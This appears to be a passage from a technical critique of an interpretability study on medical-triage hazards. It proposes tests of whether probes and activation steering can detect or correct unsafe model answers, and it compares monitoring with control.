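Basu and colleagues claim that interpretability methods cannot reliably correct a model's mistakes, even when a probe detects the hazards almost perfectly. Although this claim is negative, it needs the same tests as a positive one.

The published gap subtracts a hit rate from an AUC, two measures that are not directly comparable. The replies were also generated differently: the unsteered ones came from random sampling, while those steered at layers 22 and 23 came from always picking the most likely next token. The totals of 79 missed and 65 caught hazards match the sampled replies. If Basu and colleagues used those as the baseline, the change in generation method would alter some answers even without steering. This would explain why every direction tested at strength 1, including the random one, recovered exactly as many hazards as it lost. Generating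 unsteered replies by always picking the most likely token would settle whether this explanation is right.

For the second test, the researchers could ask for a one-word answer and use the logit margin, as Villuri and colleagues did. If the margin ranks hazards nearly as well as the probe does, a new threshold may achieve more than any steering. The third problem is that the probe may rely on confounds, since it already did well at layer 0 and most hazards came from one source. The physician's cases fall into 18 categories, so the researchers could train the probe on 17 and test it on the last to learn whether it detects danger or only recognises particular kinds of case.

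The fourth test is incomplete because Basu and colleagues never steered along the hazard direction itself. It also needs evidence that the steering method works. Galeone and colleagues had such evidence because the same kind of steering that gave mixed results for invented places removed code blocks every time. A similar success on any simple behaviour of the triage model would make its failures easier to interpret.

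Side effects could decide how to read the best result, the push that raised the number of caught hazards from 65 to 80. Before steering, the model raised 40 false alarms among 256 benign cases, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.89. If steering had only moved the criterion, the new hit rate of 80/144, or 0.556, would imply

z(specificity) = 0.89 − z(0.556) ≈ 0.75

specificity ≈ 0.77

false alarms ≈ 0.23 × 256 ≈ 58

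Eighteen extra false alarms would be enough to explain the 15 extra hazards detected without any improvement in telling hazards from benign cases. Fewer would suggest that steering improved the model's judgment, and many more would suggest that steering made it worse. Basu and colleagues could test this by applying the same steering to the 256 benign cases they already have.

The sixth test would need many more real messages than the 12 hazards in the study. The evidence so far neither establishes control of triage nor rules it out.

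### What monitoring can leave out

A monitor does not have to change the model, so testing it requires no steering and no random-direction controls. It still requires a fair comparison with the model's answers, a baseline that does not use activations to show whether the probe is worth using, and, most importantly, tests on new material. A monitor's side effects are false alarms and the time people spend on them, which depend on the threshold and on how common real hazards are.

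Confounds matter less for monitoring than for control. If the triage probe detects hazards by the names of drugs, there is little reason to expect steering along its direction to help. It may still work well as an alarm while dangerous messages keep mentioning those drugs. The probe will become unreliable when dangerous messages stop mentioning them, and the AUC on the original cases does not show this.

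The saving disappears if the alarm decides when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this, steering toward abstention only on questions their probe flagged. In Llama, the share of correct answers lost to abstention fell from 7% to 2%, and 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors remained. They had decided beforehand that success meant keeping at least 80% of that benefit while cutting the loss of correct answers by at least half. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, and first-token entropy, used as the alarm instead, met it only in Llama.
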